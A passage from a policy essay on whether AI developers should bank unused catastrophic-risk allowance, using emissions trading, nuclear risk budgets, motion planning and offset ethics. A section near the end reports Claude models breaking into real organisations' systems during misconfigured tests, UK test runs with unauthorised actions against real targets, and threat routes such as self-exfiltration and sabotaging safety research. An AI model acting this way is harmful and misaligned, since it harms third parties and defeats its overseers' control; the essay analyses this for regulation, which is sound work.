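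The developer can use those savings later, but only slowly, because the cap falls with the ceiling. It can withdraw 0.070% in year 11, 0.063% in year 12 and less each year after, so a ten-year bank takes 26 years to run down. If the developer waits more than ten years before it starts withdrawing, it can never use all its savings, because twice the sum of all remaining ceilings is by then less than the bank. A peak cap doesn't formally take anything away, but much of a large bank would be worth almost nothing to a company that plans only a few years ahead.

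The same cap also rules out the large step that makes saving attractive. By year 4, a developer that has caused no hazard has enough allowance for a step of 0.3%, but the cap for that year is 0.219%. The largest step it can ever take is 0.243%, in year 3. To permit a 0.3% step in year 4, the regulator would have to set the cap at more than four times the ceiling. A cap of 4.2 times the ceiling would allow the step in year 4 but prohibit it in year 5.

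A regulator could instead fix the cap permanently at 0.3%, which would allow the step in any year from year 4. But in year 11 the limit would be 8.6 times the ceiling, and a developer with a ten-year bank could take two such steps in consecutive years. Whatever formula it uses for the cap, the regulator still has to decide how large a single step to permit. The northeastern states could at least start from the amount of power they might need to replace, whereas AI assessors would have to estimate the hazard of advances that nobody has yet made.

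### A limit on the danger at any moment

An annual cap also does not limit how a developer spreads its hazard within the year. If a developer caused all of year 11's 0.105% hazard in one week, the annualized rate that week would be about 5.5%. Critics made the same objection to the smog discount, which controlled emissions over the season but not on the hottest days.

When a safety system at a US nuclear plant is out of service, the operator normally has a fixed time, often a few days, to repair it or shut down the reactor. In 2007 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved an alternative, based on the industry guideline NEI 06-09, that lets the operator calculate the time from a model of the plant's risk. The added probability of core damage (serious damage to the reactor's fuel) while the system is out of service may not exceed 1 in 100,000. If the missing system adds r per year to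 the risk of core damage, the operator has 0.00001/r years, up to 30 days. If r is 0.0002, the operator has about 18 days.

The operator also may not deliberately put the plant into a condition that raises the rate of core damage above 0.001 a year. Suppose a six-hour repair would raise the rate to 0.005 a year. The repair would add only about 0.0000034 to the probability of core damage, a third of the budget, but the rule still forbids planning it. Even at the highest permitted rate, using up the budget would take a little under four days.

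It makes sense to limit both the peak rate of risk and the total, even though the budget measures only total probability. A plant running at a very high rate of risk has few working safeguards left, so a mistake in the risk model matters most then. The operator also needs time to notice that something is wrong and respond. Both reasons apply to AI. A developer that relaxes several controls at once for a week may add no more total risk than one that relaxes a single control for months, but its staff have much less time to react.

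For state hazard, an AI regulator could copy the nuclear rule almost directly. It could let a developer use saved allowance to run a model under lighter controls for a while, as long as hazard never exceeded a fixed rate. Step hazard is harder to limit this way, because the danger from starting up a much more capable model may come within hours, and an annual rate is not a useful limit over so short a time. The regulator would have to limit the size of each step instead.

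The nuclear calculation also rests on much better data. Operators record how often pumps, valves and generators fail, and combine those records into an estimate for the plant. AI assessors have no comparable records. A nuclear operator that finishes a repair early can't save the unused time for the next one, so the rule shows how to limit spending from a budget but doesn't support carrying unused budget forward.

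### Comparing the limits

The table applies each rule to a developer that causes no hazard in years 1 to 10. The last column shows when the developer could take a 0.3% step if it caused no hazard before then.

| Rule | Most it may cause in year 11 | Multiple of the ceiling | When a 0.3% step is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free saving | 0.686% | 20 | From year 4 |
| Two-for-one discount above 10% of the ceiling | 0.362% | 10 | From year 8 |
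| New allowance reduced by 24% of the bank | 0.242% | 7 | Never |
| Expiry after three years | 0.164% | 4.7 | Years 4 and 5 only |
| Peak cap of three times the ceiling | 0.105% | 3 | Never |
| Bank limited to 21% of the ceiling | 0.042% | 1.2 | Never |
| No saving | 0.035% | 1 | Never |

The rules that limit risk in year 11 most tightly also rule out the large step. The two-for-one discount does badly on both counts, since it delays the step by four years and still lets a developer exceed the ceiling tenfold. The problem with expiry as a compromise is that it gives the developer a deadline. If the step isn't ready by the end of year 5, the developer can never take it unless someone makes it safer, so the developer has a strong reason to hurry in the two years when it should feel free to wait.

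A regulator that does not want to allow 0.3% steps should probably choose a peak cap. It is the only rule in the table that both sets a fixed limit on each year's risk relative to the ceiling and lets the developer keep its savings. The developer can then use those savings for smaller needs, such as a model that turns out slightly more dangerous to run than expected, or a project that runs into the new year.

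Combining rules can help, and the five-year average for radiation doses already pairs a kind of expiry date with a yearly maximum. With both a three-year expiry and a cap of three times the ceiling, the developer could still cause at most 0.105% risk in year 11. It would have 0.130% saved instead of 0.651%, so two years at or near the cap would use up nearly everything that hadn't expired, whereas a cap alone would let it exceed the ordinary ceiling every year for 26 years.

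### Who may hold the bank and sell it

The rules for the account matter as much as the limit. In the NOx programmes, any person or organisation could hold allowances, even without owning a power plant. At the end of 2008, 85,205 of the 273,208 saved allowances were in accounts other than those of the regulated plants. Outside holders make a market easier to trade in, but they would serve little purpose for AI risk, and each would have a financial interest in seeing the allowance used. When EPA suspended the Good Neighbor Plan, it converted only the allowances in the accounts of the plants concerned, so other holders who had not sold or moved theirs in time were left out.

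Letting developers sell saved allowance creates a larger problem, because one developer can buy what several others have saved and then take a riskier step than any of them could have taken alone. Suppose three developers share the standard example equally and none causes any hazard for ten years. With free saving, each may cause 0.229% in year 11. If one buys the allowance the other two have saved, it may cause 0.663% by itself, although the total that the three may cause has not changed.

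The smog discount had a similar loophole. Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 96.55*, the federal version of the rule, applied the ratio separately to the saved allowances in each account. Suppose the ratio was 40% and a company had two plants with 1,000 saved allowances each. If one plant needed to cover 800 tons and the other none, the first could cover only 700 from its own account. But if the company moved all 2,000 allowances into that account, 800 of them would count at full value, enough to cover the 800 tons without any discount. EPA noted that only companies with several plants could reduce their losses by moving allowances this way.

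A peak cap tied to each developer's own ceiling closes most of this loophole. In the three-developer example, each cap would be 0.035%, so a developer that bought its rivals' banks could still cause no more than that much risk in year 11. But a merger gets around the cap, because the merged company combines the ceilings as well as the banks. If all three merged, the new company would have a cap of 0.105% and could use it all on one step. The regulator could prevent this by keeping the old caps for each part of the business, or by cancelling the bank of any company that another developer takes over. Cancelling the bank would also remove one motive for buying a cautious rival.

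If sales are banned, a developer gains nothing by saving risk allowance it never expects to need. In Bornstein and Bedi's scheme for rationing compute, a company becomes more efficient partly because it can sell what it doesn't use. The regulator could buy back saved risk allowance and cancel it, which would reward the developer and reduce the total risk allowed over all time.

### Several developers drawing at once

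Limits on each developer don't prevent all of them from using their saved allowance in the same year. With a peak cap of three times the ceiling, three developers could together cause three times the hazard that the regulator had announced for the year. If that is too much, the developers also need a shared limit.

The Good Neighbor Plan had a peak cap for each state's power plants, which could together exceed the state's budget by 21%, or by more if they had burned unusually large amounts of fuel. Beyond that level, the plants responsible had to surrender two extra allowances for each excess ton, however many allowances they had saved. Those with pollution controls could also face enforcement under the Clean Air Act if they had emitted well above their own past rates.

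That system works out who was responsible after the season has ended, which is too late to prevent a catastrophe, so an AI regulator would have to require developers to book withdrawals in advance. Suppose it limited the total risk from all developers in year 11 to twice the ceiling, leaving 0.035% of savings available. If three developers each asked for 0.02%, it could not grant every request in full. It could give each of them 0.0116%, but none might then have enough for the step it had planned. If it served them in the order they applied, they would have a reason to apply before they knew whether they were ready. Letting them take turns over several years would avoid both problems, but one developer would have to wait while a competitor went ahead.

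### When the regulator may cancel it

Regulators treated saved allowances in opposite ways when the smog programmes ended. At the end of 2002, administrators retired all the saved allowances so that the next programme could begin without them. They provided about 25,000 new allowances in the states concerned, valid for only two seasons, and most of those states shared them out in proportion to the old savings. In 2009, EPA instead carried all the saved allowances into the next programme at full value.

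Cancelling all saved allowance protects the new programme, but companies that expect it will use what they can beforehand, and those that don't will trust the regulator less next time. Carrying all of it over respects savers' expectations but starts the new programme with a surplus. The 2003 pool was a sensible compromise because it replaced some of the savings with allowance that expired soon. An AI regulator would do best to publish its conversion rule at the outset, before anybody has saved much, because the promise is then easy to make and harder to attack as favouritism.

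The rules should also settle what happens to saved allowance when a developer stops operating. Under the Good Neighbor Plan, owners of closed power plants could keep their saved allowances or sell them. For AI, cancelling saved allowance would make more sense. A developer that has closed no longer needs a reward for its caution, and cancelling its unused allowance lowers the all-time total by that amount.

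Savings can also serve as a deposit against breaches of the limit. In the federal NOx programme, a source without enough allowances automatically lost three of the next season's allowances for each ton it failed to cover. In 2008 only two of 2,568 units fell short, by 63 tons in all, and EPA took 189 allowances. An AI regulator could apply the same ratio to a developer that exceeds its limit, but take the penalty immediately from the developer's savings. A developer with 0.1% saved would lose 0.03% for exceeding its limit by 0.01%. If a developer had no savings, the regulator would have to reduce a later ceiling, and would face the same difficulties as a lender trying to collect a debt.

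## Whether past restraint leaves anything to spend

Rules for limiting, selling or cancelling a bank depend on the bank containing something. In a carbon market it does, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. If a factory emits one tonne less in 2020, the air in 2025 still holds about one tonne less. When the factory uses the saved permit in 2025, it only brings the concentration back to where it would have been without the earlier cut.

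A year of low AI risk leaves no safety margin for later years. Suppose a developer causes a 0.06% risk of catastrophe in year 1 instead of 0.1%. If no catastrophe happens that year, the world in year 2 is no safer than if the risk had been 0.1%.

Smog is a closer parallel to AI risk than carbon is. The nitrogen oxides that help form smog leave the air within days, so a power plant that ran cleanly in the summer of 2000 did not make the air any cleaner in 2002. The northeastern US states let plants save allowances anyway. A regulator can therefore allow saving even when past restraint has no lasting physical effect, but it needs some other reason to do so.

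Danger that takes time to appear is a partial exception. The downloadable model's whole hazard of 0.05%, or 0.01% a year for five years, counts against the year of release. If the developer decides not to release it, the world is 0.01% safer in each of those years. At the end of year 3, the saved allowance of 0.05% therefore still includes 0.02% for the safety to come in years 4 and 5, but by the end of year 5 it includes none.

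Radiation is an extreme case of delayed danger because cancer can take decades to develop. So a 50-year-old worker with a low past dose has less risk ahead than a colleague with a high one. This gave the dose bank a physical basis that most saved AI allowance would lack, but US regulators still closed the bank.

### The same risk seen from year 0 and from year 10

Before year 1 begins, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−ΣH), where ΣH is the hazard of all years added together. Only the sum matters, which is why free saving treats the years as interchangeable. By the end of year 10, people know that they have survived the first ten years. Their chance of surviving all later years is the chance of surviving every year divided by the chance of surviving the first ten:

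e^(−(H₁ + … + H₁₀ + H₁₁ + …)) / e^(−(H₁ + … + H₁₀)) = e^(−(H₁₁ + H₁₂ + …))

The first ten hazards cancel out. The table compares three developers at that point.

| Record in years 1 to 10 | Hazard so far | Still permitted if savings and debts count | Still permitted if only later ceilings count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used every allowance in full | 0.651% | 0.349% | 0.349% |
| Caused no hazard | 0% | 1.000% | 0.349% |
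| Exceeded its allowances by 0.2% in total | 0.851% | 0.149% | 0.349% |

If developers can save unused allowance, the one that has used the least is allowed to cause almost three times as much risk from then on as the one that has used all of its allowance. Using the saved allowance adds the full 0.651% to the risk people face at that time, and the developer's earlier caution does not reduce it.

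The same reasoning implies that debts should be cancelled. The third developer took extra risk, and the world survived it. Making it repay 0.2% would make people safer, but so would cutting 0.2% from the allowance of a developer that had never borrowed. Someone who rejects savings because the past no longer matters must therefore forgive the debt too, or find another reason to collect it. The obvious reason is deterrence, since developers would exceed their allowances if they expected forgiveness. But defenders of saving can also appeal to incentives.

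Taken to its conclusion, the argument would also undermine the falling ceiling. A new regulator in year 11, just as willing as the first to accept a total hazard of 1%, could reset the ceiling to 0.1%. If regulators did this every ten years, developers could cause a total hazard of 6.5% in a century, and the total would keep growing.

Opponents of saving can avoid this by treating the schedule as a promise to the people alive in each year. If unused allowance lapses, people alive at the end of year 10 face a total risk of at most 0.349% from then on, whatever the developer did before. Free saving guarantees them only a 1% limit, the same one people accepted in year 1.

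### Planning a journey with a limited chance of crashing

Engineers face a similar problem when they program vehicles. Ono and Williams (2008), in *Efficient Motion Planning Algorithm for Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, proposed a way to plan a vehicle's movements that guarantees the probability of failure stays within a set limit. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, give the example of a racing car that may have at most a 0.1% chance of hitting a wall during the race. The driver can divide that risk in any way, as long as the parts add up to no more than 0.1%. The driver does better to stay well clear of the wall on the straight, where going closer gains nothing, and cut in close at the corner, where it saves time, than to keep the same distance all the way round.

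Free saving applies this idea to years instead of stretches of track. But the driver in the example makes the whole plan before starting, and the difficulty arises when a driver replans along the way.

*Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a track with two sharp curves and a 10% limit on the chance of crashing. Taking the first curve at 100 mph carries a 10% risk, as does taking the second at 90 mph, while 70 mph is safe at both. The best plan is to take the first curve at 100 and the second at 70. A driver who gets through the first curve and then plans again with a fresh 10% limit will take the second at 90. The probability of crashing at one of the curves is then 10% + 0.9 × 10% = 19%.

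Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, explain why this happens. They call a series of decisions time consistent if the plan that was best at the outset is still best when the planner recalculates later. Many ordinary planning problems are time consistent if each decision depends on the current state, such as a car's position and speed. Adding a limit on the probability of failure breaks this consistency, because the limit covers every path the system might have taken, while a planner who recalculates halfway through sees only the path it did take.

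Measuring risk differently doesn't necessarily make a plan time-consistent. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) cites a finding that a risk-limited plan can be inconsistent even when its goal and its limit both use time-consistent measures. Keeping track of the past does help. Carpentier and colleagues restore consistency by letting decisions depend on the probability of each state the system might be in, though they consider this intractable in practice. For limits on the chance of exceeding a budget, *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) notes that a planner can work step by step if it also records the cost accumulated so far. For catastrophic risk, that record is a single number, the cumulative hazard to date.

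Huang and colleagues built such a record into a planner for self-driving trucks. Its risk budget can start with a fixed amount and grow at every step, and the planner subtracts the risk of each action, so unused risk carries forward. The planner must also keep enough in the budget for an emergency stop. With a 1% limit, the truck crashed in 1.0% of 1,000 simulated trips past a turning vehicle. A planner that applied a fresh limit at each step crashed in 0.1% but had higher driving costs. Each of these trips contained only one risky event. The second planner is often overcautious in practice, but it can still break the limit when a trip contains more than one such event, as on the racetrack.

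This is good evidence that a running total can keep overall risk within a limit while leaving room for a difficult moment, but it doesn't explain why people in year 10 should care about the total. The owner of a thousand racing cars has a reason to care, because replanning would wreck about 190 of them instead of 100, and the owner pays for all of them. A regulator has only one world, and if it has survived to year 10, the hazards of years 1 to 9 have harmed nobody.

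### The promise behind the savings

Defenders of saving can accept all of this and reply that the developer held back in year 1 because the regulator had promised it could use the allowance later. Patents rest on the same kind of promise. Once an invention exists, the public would gain from copying it freely, but fewer people would invent things if governments cancelled patents whenever that became convenient.

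The reply is sound, but the regulator's promise becomes harder to believe as the bank grows. After seven years without hazard, a developer has saved 0.522%, which is more than all the allowances still to come (0.478%). By the end of year 10, cancelling the bank removes 0.651% of permitted hazard, while a developer that loses all trust in the regulator and uses every later allowance in full can cause only 0.349%. If the developer would otherwise have used its whole bank, breaking the promise makes people safer. The developer can predict this, and it won't save if it expects to lose its savings. More realistically, a developer whose models cause 0.03% a year has a bank of 0.351% after ten years, about equal to the 0.349% that the regulator risks by destroying the developer's trust.

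This calculation also leaves out some reasons for regulators to keep their word. Other developers are watching, and a court might protect the saved allowance. Small balances are safer still, because cancelling them gains the regulator little and could make developers less cautious for many years afterwards.

A second reply is that people should judge a rule from the date they adopt it. Safety guarantees in engineering often work this way. *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (2018), for example, proves that a controller keeps within its limits on the probability of failure, as calculated from the system's starting state. On this view, a public that in year 0 accepted a 1% risk over all time has already accepted that a developer might spend its savings in year 11. The same reasoning applies to debts and the falling ceiling, and it means that a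 new government can't start again at 0.1%.

But it only shows that a regulator should keep a promise it has made. The regulator could instead announce in year 0 that unused allowance will lapse, and a developer would then have no savings to defend. The choice between the two rules should depend on how much extra restraint the promise brings about. If a developer leaves allowance unused only because demand for its models was weak, the promise allows more risk later without having made the developer any more cautious.

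### Safety research and double counting

The most natural argument that past restraint leaves something to spend is that it gives time for safety research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI development, assumes that a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36. If that is right, a year of restraint used for safety research also lowers the risk in later years.

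However, the annual ceiling already rewards this. Suppose a step carries a hazard of 0.3% in year 1, and the developer spends two years on safety research before taking it. At the model's rate, the hazard falls to 0.107% after one year and 0.038% after two. The step would then use less than half of year 3's ceiling of 0.081%, so the developer would need no savings to take it. If the regulator also lets the developer carry forward its unused 0.19% from years 1 and 2, the developer may cause 0.271% risk in year 3, enough for seven steps at 0.038% each. The same research would then both lower the developer's risk estimate and increase the risk it is allowed to cause.

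Moral philosophers reject a similar claim to double credit. Barry and Cullity (2021) ask when someone may impose a risk on others after reducing another risk by the same amount. In *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks*, Berkey discusses one of their cases, in which people downstream on a polluted river pay a man to remove 100 units of a toxin. He does, then releases 100 units himself while boating. He can't use the removal to justify the boat trip, because his agreement with the residents already obliged him to remove the toxin. A developer is rewarded through its risk estimate rather than a fee, but it is also asking for credit twice.

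The case also bears on what counts as restraint. If the law already requires developers to keep risk as low as they reasonably can, part of their unused allowance comes from meeting that duty, and by Barry and Cullity's reasoning that part earns no credit.

A developer might object that the assessor hasn't yet recognised the value of its research. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. Existing models rely on assumptions, and their results vary widely with them. In one set of calculations, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes that a pause always cuts cumulative hazard by the same proportion and varies only the danger without a pause. The probability of catastrophe after the pause then ranges from 1.9% to 57.2%. If an assessor can't yet tell whether research has lowered the hazard, a regulator has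 no good basis for granting extra allowance for that research.

Published research is an exception. If a developer releases a method that makes its rivals' models safer, their risk estimates fall, while its own may not. The regulator could reasonably reward the developer. But the reward should depend on the research rather than on unused allowance, because a developer can have either without the other.

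### Who was spared and who is exposed

The argument so far depends on treating "people" as a single group, but some die and others are born between the year of saving and the year of spending. Suppose one developer causes no hazard for ten years and then spends its whole bank, while another uses its full allowance every year. Someone who dies at the end of year 10 gains from the first developer's restraint and never faces the spending. Someone who lives through both periods faces the same total risk from either developer, but faces it later from the first. A child born at the end of year 10 faces a risk of up to 1% instead of 0.349%, without having lived through the safer years.

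An earlier catastrophe would have prevented the child's birth, so the child could be said to have gained from past restraint too. But this is true only if coming into existence counts as a benefit, which many philosophers doubt.

Barry and Cullity's *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset* compares two boaters to show why it matters which groups bear the risk. Meg releases toxin into a river and runs an extractor in the same river, so nobody downstream is more likely to fall ill. Greg releases toxin into one river and cleans another. The total is unchanged, but he has made one town's prospects worse and can't easily justify that by the other town's gain. A developer that banks unused allowance for ten years before using it resembles Meg to people alive throughout, at least when they judge the plan from the start, but it resembles Greg to anyone born in the meantime.

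Barry and Cullity accept that real carbon offsets have a similar problem, because trees usually absorb the carbon some time after it is emitted, but they consider the effect very small. They start from an estimate that one person's lifetime emissions shorten other people's lives by about six months in total, which assumes the carbon stays in the air for more than 1,000 years. If the offsets work a year late on average, about a thousandth of that harm remains, or roughly four hours of lost life.

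This calculation depends on carbon staying in the air. The emission and the offset overlap for all but one of those thousand years and cancel out during that time. Restraint in year 1 lowers the hazard only in that year, so it cancels none of the hazard that spending in year 11 adds for people living then.

A developer that saves unused allowance also hasn't removed any risk. Meg extracts toxin that would otherwise have reached the town, whereas the developer is more like a boater who stays home on Monday and claims credit for it on Tuesday. Staying home counts as a reduction only if the baseline is that the boater goes out on Monday. The closest equivalent to Meg would be a developer that makes other companies' existing models safer in the same year that it adds its own risk.

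It is harder to say whether a developer should get credit for paying a careless rival to cancel a training run. Barry and Cullity would give no credit to a developer that also adds risk of its own. Berkey thinks this is too strict. Suppose a river already contains 1,000 units of toxin, a boat trip adds 100, and extracting 100 costs $100. A neighbour who is about to go boating will cancel for $50. If a boater extracts 100 units, 1,100 remain in the river, because the neighbour still goes. If the boater instead pays the neighbour to cancel and spends another $50 on extraction, only 1,050 remain, yet Barry and Cullity's principle allows only the first choice. Berkey would let the boater count the cancelled trip, provided the boater spends at least as much in total as it would cost to extract everything their own trip adds.

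Elson, in *Carbon Offsets and Shifting Harms*, argues that offsets probably do move harm from some people to others, but that this need not be unjust and that nobody can avoid it anyway. Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms*, replies that the delay in offsetting can increase the risk, and that not emitting at all is a defensible default. Elson's point has some force for AI, since any timetable for risk favours some people over others. A developer that uses its full allowance early exposes people alive now to more risk than one that saves it.

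Contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle permitting it, suggests a stricter test. Its "ex ante" form compares the prospects that each person has before anyone knows the outcome. A newborn in year 11 could object that free saving can add as much as 0.651% to the risk of catastrophe in exchange for caution that benefited others. The developer would need to point to some benefit for that child, such as better medicine from the new model. It couldn't promise compensation if things went wrong. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* notes that people often treat compensation as necessary to justify permitting risky activities, and argues that the ex ante version can't explain why victims are owed it. Victims of an irreversible catastrophe might never receive it, whichever theory applies.

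The objection on behalf of newcomers is stronger for older savings. About 130 million babies are born each year, in a world of a little over 8 billion people. After ten years, roughly one person in seven would be too young to have benefited from restraint in year 1, compared with about one in twenty after three years. An expiry date of a few years therefore meets most of this objection, but it doesn't meet the argument from conditional survival, because spending 0.04% that a developer saved last year adds as much to this year's risk as spending 0.04% saved ten years ago.

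## Whether unused allowance is real or a product of mistaken estimates

So far, a developer's reported hazard of 0.06% has been assumed to equal the hazard it actually caused. Emissions markets can usually rely on reported figures because a power company measures the sulphur dioxide leaving its chimneys, so each saved allowance represents a ton the plant could have emitted but didn't. But an assessor can only forecast an AI model's hazard, and if the forecast is too low, the developer can save allowance it has already used.

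### How an error becomes allowance

Suppose half of all models have a true hazard of 0.02% a year and the other half 0.2%, and the assessor tells them apart correctly 80% of the time. Out of 100 models, the assessor rates 50 as low-hazard. Forty of those ratings are right and ten are wrong, so the average true hazard of a model rated low is

0.8 × 0.02% + 0.2 × 0.2% = 0.056%.

Under a ceiling of 0.1%, the developer of such a model records a saving of 0.08%. The true saving is 0.044% on average, and the other 0.036% is error.

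Mistakes in the opposite direction don't cancel this out. The assessor also rates ten safe models at 0.2%, which is above the ceiling, so their developers save nothing and have to change the models or keep them out of service. Most overestimates therefore never enter the bank to offset the underestimates there.

A dangerous model with a low rating breaks the annual ceiling whether or not the regulator allows saving, but saving makes the same mistake count twice. In the first two years of the standard example, the ceilings are 0.1% and 0.09%. Suppose the assessor gets year 2 right. If unused allowance lapses, the developer causes an average risk of 0.056% in year 1 and at most 0.09% in year 2, for a total of at most 0.146%, which is within the permitted 0.19%. If the developer instead saves 0.08% in year 1 and uses it in year 2, the total rises to 0.226%. Free saving therefore uses up the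 margin for error that lapsed allowance would provide.

The largest savings are the most likely to rest on underestimates. A model can get a very low rating because it is very safe, because assessors greatly underestimated its hazard, or both. Suppose the typical model has a hazard of 0.06%, and assessors' errors vary about as widely as the true hazards do. The best guess for any model's hazard is then about halfway between its rating and 0.06%.

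| Rating | Recorded saving | Best guess of true hazard | Expected true saving | Share of recorded saving that is error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.055% | 0.045% | 10% |
| 0.03% | 0.07% | 0.045% | 0.055% | 21% |
| 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.035% | 0.065% | 28% |

An assessor could correct for this by reporting 0.056% instead of 0.02% in the first example. But it would have to know how often it makes mistakes and how common dangerous models are. If only one model in ten were dangerous, a model rated low would have an average hazard of about 0.025%, and 94% of the recorded saving would be real. Nobody knows whether the first example or this one is closer to the truth.

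### Why time does not correct the estimates

Errors that varied at random from year to year would rarely occur several years in a row. Suppose each low rating has a one in five chance of being wrong. If a developer ran a new model every year and a new assessor judged each one, the chance that five low ratings in a row were all wrong would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. But a developer tends to build its next model much as it built the last, and an assessor tends to reuse its tests. In the extreme case, where the same model is assessed by the same method every year, a single mistake affects all five ratings, and the chance that all five are wrong is one in five.

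Over those five years, the ceilings in the standard example add up to 0.41%. A developer rated at 0.02% a year appears to have used 0.1% and saved 0.31%. If its model is one of the dangerous ones, it has caused a 1% risk, which is the entire all-time total, and can still use the 0.31%.

A year without a catastrophe is little evidence of whether a low rating is mistaken, because even the dangerous model gets through a year safely 99.8% of the time. If the chance that a low-rated model is dangerous starts at 20%, one year without a catastrophe lowers it to 19.97%, and ten lower it to 19.7%. Lowering it to 10% would take about 450 such years.

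The absence of smaller incidents is more informative than the absence of catastrophes. If dangerous models cause a visible minor incident in half of all years and safe ones in only 5%, one year without an incident cuts the probability that the models are dangerous from 20% to about 12%. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) relied on similar evidence when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This reasoning works only if someone would notice the incidents.

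### What is known about the estimates

AI companies have not yet said how much risk they would accept or measured how much of that allowance they use. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, and none expressed its tolerance as a probability combined with a severity. OpenAI, for example, describes severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept.

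The scores measure written commitments, so a company with good private estimates could still score badly. The standard is also deliberately demanding, and Stelling and colleagues judged Anthropic on a policy that it replaced in February 2026. Even so, a regulator can't subtract the risk a company has used from a ceiling if the company has never put a number on that risk.

Anthropic states the conclusions of its risk reports in words rather than probabilities. In February 2026 it put the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 at "very low but not negligible". Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, also rated the risk from the more capable Claude Mythos Preview "very low", but higher than the risk from earlier models. In August the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". If a regulator had counted "very low" as 0.02% and "low" as 0.05%,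 the change would have reduced a year's unused allowance under a 0.1% ceiling from 0.08% to 0.05%. With different numbers, it might have eliminated the unused allowance.

METR (2026), an outside review, examined Anthropic's argument in its February report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research, and judged the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, based on evidence that appeared later, including its own tests. A regulator that credited unused allowance when the report came out would have relied on the inadequate evidence.

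Capability evaluations also give only a lower bound, since a model may be able to do more than testers draw out of it, as *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) points out. The paper recommends numerical estimates wherever possible, but warns that for some AI risks the error bars are unacceptably large. By August 2026, Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests no longer registered increases in its models' capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). If an assessor relied on such tests, a developer could train a stronger model and receive the same hazard rating as before.

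### The incidents that Anthropic found in its old records

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed the records of its cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet and broke into a real organisation's systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the company's first search, of 141,000 transcripts, missed a fourth case. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no more.

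Earlier assessments had focused on other dangers. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi lists the eight routes to disaster considered in Anthropic's August report, including a model copying itself out of the company and a model sabotaging safety research. None involves a model attacking strangers during a test because it dismissed signs that they were real. thezvi also asks why anyone should trust Anthropic to notice a model misbehaving, since it found these cases only in a large review prompted by events at OpenAI.

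None of the incidents came close to a catastrophe, and the models were running without their usual safeguards. The August report also took account of a separate incident in tests by the UK AI Security Institute. It concluded that the company's arguments probably still supported "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain. The timing matters most for a bank of saved allowance, because Anthropic issued its February and April ratings before it knew about any of these incidents, and a regulator would have credited the savings for those months in full.

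A longer gap came to light in April. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for nearly a year on the systems used by outside contractors who rate the model's answers. Roughly 50,000 people had exchanged about 133 million messages with models there. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have caught. When Anthropic later searched the messages it had kept, it found no evidence of worrying misuse, but it revised its earlier risk rating. An assessor who assumed the filters were working would have underestimated the hazard for eleven months.

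Some parts of the estimate can be measured. The UK institute ran one test 122 times on several models, and in ten runs a model took unauthorised action against real targets. An assessor can use such a rate to compare models or to check whether a new safeguard works. But no record shows how many such incidents to expect for each catastrophe, so getting from this rate to a hazard of 0.02% or 0.2% still takes judgement.

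### Kyoto's hot air

Climate policy has had to deal with large surpluses that countries did not earn by cutting emissions. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, industrialised countries received tradable units for 2008 to 2012, each allowing one tonne of emissions, and could carry unused units into the next period. By the end of 2012 they had more than 13 billion left over. Kollmuss (2013), in *Doha Decisions on the Kyoto Surplus Explained*, puts Russia's share at 5.8 billion and Ukraine's at 2.6 billion.

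Most of the surplus came from generous targets. Negotiators generally set the targets relative to 1990, although emissions in the former Eastern bloc had collapsed since then. Poland, for example, promised to cut emissions by 6% from their 1988 level when they were already about 20% below it, according to *Will Doha Burst the Hot Air bubble?* (2012) in the campaigners' newsletter ECO. Critics called the surplus "hot air". If countries had used all of it, those with new targets could have met them without further cuts until well after 2020.

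At a conference in Doha in 2012, governments let countries keep the whole surplus but limited its use. Each country had to put its old units in a separate reserve and could draw on them only if its emissions exceeded its new allocation. It could buy old units from other countries, up to 2% of its own first-period allocation. Countries without a new target, such as Russia, couldn't sell to countries that had one.

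Governments also acted against new hot air. The new period lasted eight years, and a country had to cancel any part of its new allocation that exceeded eight times its average annual emissions in 2008 to 2010. In Kollmuss's example, a country that emitted 1,500 tonnes in 1990 accepts a target of 80% of that, which gives it 9,600 units for the eight years. It emitted only 1,000 tonnes a year in 2008 to 2010, so it may use 8,000 units and has to cancel 1,600. Kollmuss reports an estimate that the rule would cancel about 3.6 billion units and turn a surplus of 2.7 billion into a shortage of 2.2 billion. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan threatened to pull out.

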